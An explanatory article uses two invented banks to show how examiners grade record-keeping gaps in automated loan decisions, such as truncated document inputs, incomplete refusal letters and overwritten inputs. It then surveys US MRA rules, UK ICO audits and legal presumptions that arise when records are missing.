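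The letter also omits the applicant's five credit applications in two months, which lowered her score. With an average number of applications, she would have scored 671, and the bank would have approved her without an underwriter's review. Because her score was inconclusive, Regulation B required the letter to give reasons from both the score and the underwriter. Larkfield's letter program has copied only the underwriter's reasons since 2 March, in 1,140 letters.

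### The reviewer's log

The underwriter spent about three minutes on the case, enough to read 240 words and check a percentage. Her permissions let her approve the loan, and she had made exceptions to the 35% limit for other applicants that month. She was therefore a real reviewer, but she never opened the documents. Her screen was headed "Summary of uploaded documents" and did not show that six pages were missing.

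The examiner concludes that the reviewer checked the summary but not the evidence. The head of personal lending, who approved that screen and is the accountable owner, is responsible for most of the repair. Larkfield also needs to reconsider the application using the correct debts.

### A right decision without records, a wrong one with them

Marlow Bank, also invented and of similar size, refused a man a loan in the same week. Marlow's policy excludes anyone with an open bankruptcy case, and public court records show that he had one. The refusal was therefore correct under the bank's own rules. But Marlow overwrote his application data in June and can't say which of two model versions it used, so the examiner can't tell whether the bank knew about the bankruptcy and refused him because of it.

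The grades below are judgements about these two banks, not an official scale. They depend on whether anyone can recover the missing information, how many other people the gap may affect and whether it could conceal harm.

| Gap | What the examiner can't know | How serious | What repair would satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow overwrote the input | Whether the system had the right facts, about him or anyone else | High, because nobody can recreate the data | A snapshot for every decision, checked on files the examiner picks |
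| Marlow can't name the version | Which rules applied, and who else they affected | High | Software that writes the version into each record, and past dates rebuilt from release logs |
| Larkfield's model received 20 of 26 pages | Nothing, because the log shows it | High for applicants, low for the review | All pages passed on, and a recheck of refusals with long uploads |
| Larkfield's letters left out the score's reasons | Nothing, because the bank stored the factors | High, with 1,140 letters affected | A corrected program and new letters |
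| Larkfield's underwriter didn't open the documents | Whether she would have noticed the payoff letter | Medium | The source page shown beside each figure, and tests with planted errors |

Larkfield did more harm to its applicant, who went without a loan for months, and its good records don't excuse that. But Larkfield can correct her case and look for others like it, while Marlow can't show that the people it refused that week fared any better than she did.

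### Finding the people an error affected

The bank automatically refuses applicants who score below 600. Suppose that in July a Larkfield employee updating the rules types 610 instead. The mistake is live for 11 days, and the bank decides 640 applications a day, so 7,040 decisions may be affected.

Larkfield logs the rule set and score for each decision, so it can search for everyone who scored from 600 to 609 under the faulty rules. The search finds 212 people, all of whom should have gone to an underwriter. Some would have been refused anyway, so the bank has to review each case. At 20 minutes per file, that takes about 71 hours.

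If Marlow made the same mistake, it would have to redo all 7,040 decisions, which would take about 2,350 hours, or more than a year of one person's work. It could skip the approved applicants if it had a history of its rules showing that the error had only raised the minimum. Because Marlow overwrites its inputs, some of the new results would also be wrong.

A random sample could help Marlow estimate how many people the error affected, but it would leave nearly all of the 212 unidentified.

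### How US bank examiners grade what they find

The main written criticism in a US bank examination is a matter requiring attention (MRA), which goes to the bank's board and which the bank must correct. A joint rule from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) narrowed the use of MRAs from 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), ranks concerns about policies, process and documentation below material financial risks.

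| Response | When examiners can use it | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement action | A practice likely to cause the bank material financial harm, a violation of law, or certain other grounds | Obey the order or pay the penalty |
| MRA | Imprudent conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause such harm, or has caused it, or a violation of banking law | Correct it and name who is responsible |
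| Other violation | A violation of banking law that doesn't lead to an MRA or enforcement action | Correct it if directed to |
| Supervisory observation | A weakness that doesn't meet the MRA standard | Nothing |

The agencies intend to issue MRAs for violations of law only if the violation is substantive, for example because it forms a pattern or has more than a minimal effect on customers, a term that includes applicants. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act counts as a banking law. Larkfield's 1,140 incomplete letters would therefore probably justify an MRA. If Marlow overwrote many inputs, that would probably justify one too, because Regulation B's 25-month retention period hadn't ended.

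The page limit, which harmed the applicant most, might lead only to an observation. No rule clearly requires a bank to read all 26 pages, and wrongly refusing a $12,000 loan barely affects its finances. Marlow's inability to name the model version would probably also lead only to an observation, since Regulation B doesn't clearly cover versions and SR 26-2 is only guidance.

The agencies won't issue MRAs for violations of federal consumer financial law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, which the CFPB supervises for compliance with those laws. If Larkfield were twice as large, the OCC couldn't use an MRA for the letters.

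Supporters of the rule told the agencies that many findings concerned non-financial risks and took up more and more of bank employees' time. The OCC expects the change to save banks more than $100 million a year. Opponents argued that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial risk, but the agencies said this didn't match their experience. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* that the rule makes banks more responsible for managing such risks themselves. That may work for risks that eventually cost a bank money, but it gives banks little reason to look for applicants they wrongly refused.

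### From finding to closure

An OCC examiner writes an MRA under five headings, called the Five Cs in the OCC's manual for examiners, *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). For Larkfield's letters, the entries might read as follows.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Concern | From 2 March, 1,140 refusal letters left out reasons from the score, contrary to Regulation B |
| Cause | The letter program copies only the underwriter's reason |
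| Consequence | Applicants don't learn what lowered their scores |
| Corrective action | Correct the violation and prevent it from recurring |
| Commitment | The head of personal lending will finish by 30 November |

The examiner must say what needs fixing without prescribing in detail how to fix it, and then normally checks progress every quarter. When the bank reports that it has finished, the examiner confirms that the correction works. If the bank's internal auditors have checked the correction and the OCC rates them satisfactory, the examiner relies heavily on their work. Once the correction is confirmed, the examiner must close the MRA without waiting to see whether the improvement lasts. If the bank misses its deadline or the correction fails, the MRA is past due, and the OCC may escalate it to an enforcement action.

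The examiner can also require a lookback, a search of past records for more cases, but only with a senior official's approval and in limited circumstances, such as substantial harm to consumers or a pattern of violations. The manual tells examiners to weigh the benefits against the burden, particularly the cost of manual reviews and the limits of the data. This could favour banks with poor records. Searching Larkfield's log for the 212 applicants would take almost no work, while redoing 7,040 decisions at Marlow might look too expensive to require.

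Lesser criticisms get much less follow-up. OCC examiners may not track whether a bank has corrected an "other violation", but FDIC examiners can turn one into an MRA if they find it uncorrected at a later visit. Examiners also cannot escalate an observation just because the bank ignored it, but they can use the underlying facts when they rate the bank. A further OCC proposal, *Violations of Laws or Regulations* (2026), would rename the agency's lesser violations "technical". Its example is a lender's failure to send a notice that Regulation B requires about an incomplete application.

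The Federal Reserve isn't part of the joint rule but has moved in the same direction, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. In April, its *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) told staff to base safety-related MRAs on a significant probability of significant financial harm. If a bank finds such a problem itself and promptly starts a reasonable fix, staff should normally make only an observation. That gives banks a reason to test their own files, such as with the proof drill. The Federal Reserve replaced the statement in September, and it is unconfirmed whether the replacement kept these details.

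### The same gaps in a data protection audit

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives documentation more weight. Its auditors give each area they cover an assurance rating and describe the weaknesses they find, according to its *A Guide to AI Audits*. An older note by the law firm Ashfords explains that a "limited" rating means considerable scope for improvement and "very limited" means a substantial risk of breaking the law.

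The template for these reports, the ICO's *AI Data Protection Audit Report*, lists each control next to the firm's failure to meet it, a recommendation and a priority. One sample control, a documented process for managing new versions of AI systems, has the priority "urgent". A UK lender with Marlow's version problem could receive an urgent recommendation, while Marlow might get only an observation that it can ignore.

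The ICO reviews progress about six months after an audit and publishes a summary of the report. Its recommendations aren't orders, but according to its *Assessment Notice Audit Process Manual*, it can impose a compulsory audit where it has identified high risks or a firm repeatedly fails to comply.

American insurance regulators also criticise poor files. Claims Journal's *Improper Documentation a Frequent Reason for Claims Handling Citations* (2020) reports a Wolters Kluwer analysis that found claims had been the leading source of citations throughout the company's 16 years of studies. Some examination reports become public, including the California Department of Insurance's *Website Published Report of the Targeted Market Conduct Examination* (2026), which covers State Farm General's handling of claims from the Palisades and Eaton fires. In a related case, the department alleges that the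 insurer made unreasonably low offers and, in some claims, failed to document adjustments.

### What a missing record says about the decision

According to The Regulatory Review article on proof drills, when a firm can't produce a case file, the review comes to depend on "inference and narrative rather than evidence". How much an examiner can infer depends on why the record is missing.

Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 applicants, 500 of them (5%) wrongly. If a storage fault destroys a random tenth of the files, about 50 wrong refusals and 950 correct ones lose their records. The share of wrong refusals among the missing files is still 5%, so a missing file is not evidence of whether that refusal was right or wrong. But if employees delete half the files on wrong refusals, 250 of those go missing along with the 950, and the share rises to 21%, though most of the missing files still belong to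 correct refusals.

An examiner can look for this pattern by comparing loss rates. If Marlow has lost the inputs for 20% of a random sample but 80% of the cases where applicants complained, a storage fault probably isn't the cause. The examiner can also check the bank's deletion log.

US federal courts draw a similar line for electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a party loses a record it should have kept for a lawsuit because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the record can't be replaced. The court may presume that the record was unfavourable to that party, or tell a jury that it may do so, only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the record. If the party was only careless, the court can still order milder measures to repair the harm to the other side's case.

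In *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001), a federal appeals court also held that destroying hiring records that a regulation required an employer to keep could support an adverse inference in a discrimination case. The person suing still had to show that the employer was at fault and that the records were relevant. A refused borrower might make a similar argument under Regulation B's record-keeping rule, but the stricter test in Rule 37(e) would apply to electronic records.

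Sometimes a firm loses without any inference, because it has the burden of proof. Medicare's auditors can count a payment as improper if the doctor's records don't support it, even if the patient needed the treatment. Under the GDPR, a firm that relies on a person's consent must be able to demonstrate it, so a lender with no record that an applicant agreed to an automated decision can't rely on her consent, even if she gave it.

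The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer fails to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive covers harm such as injury and damaged property, so it could help a patient hurt by faulty diagnostic software but not a rejected loan applicant.
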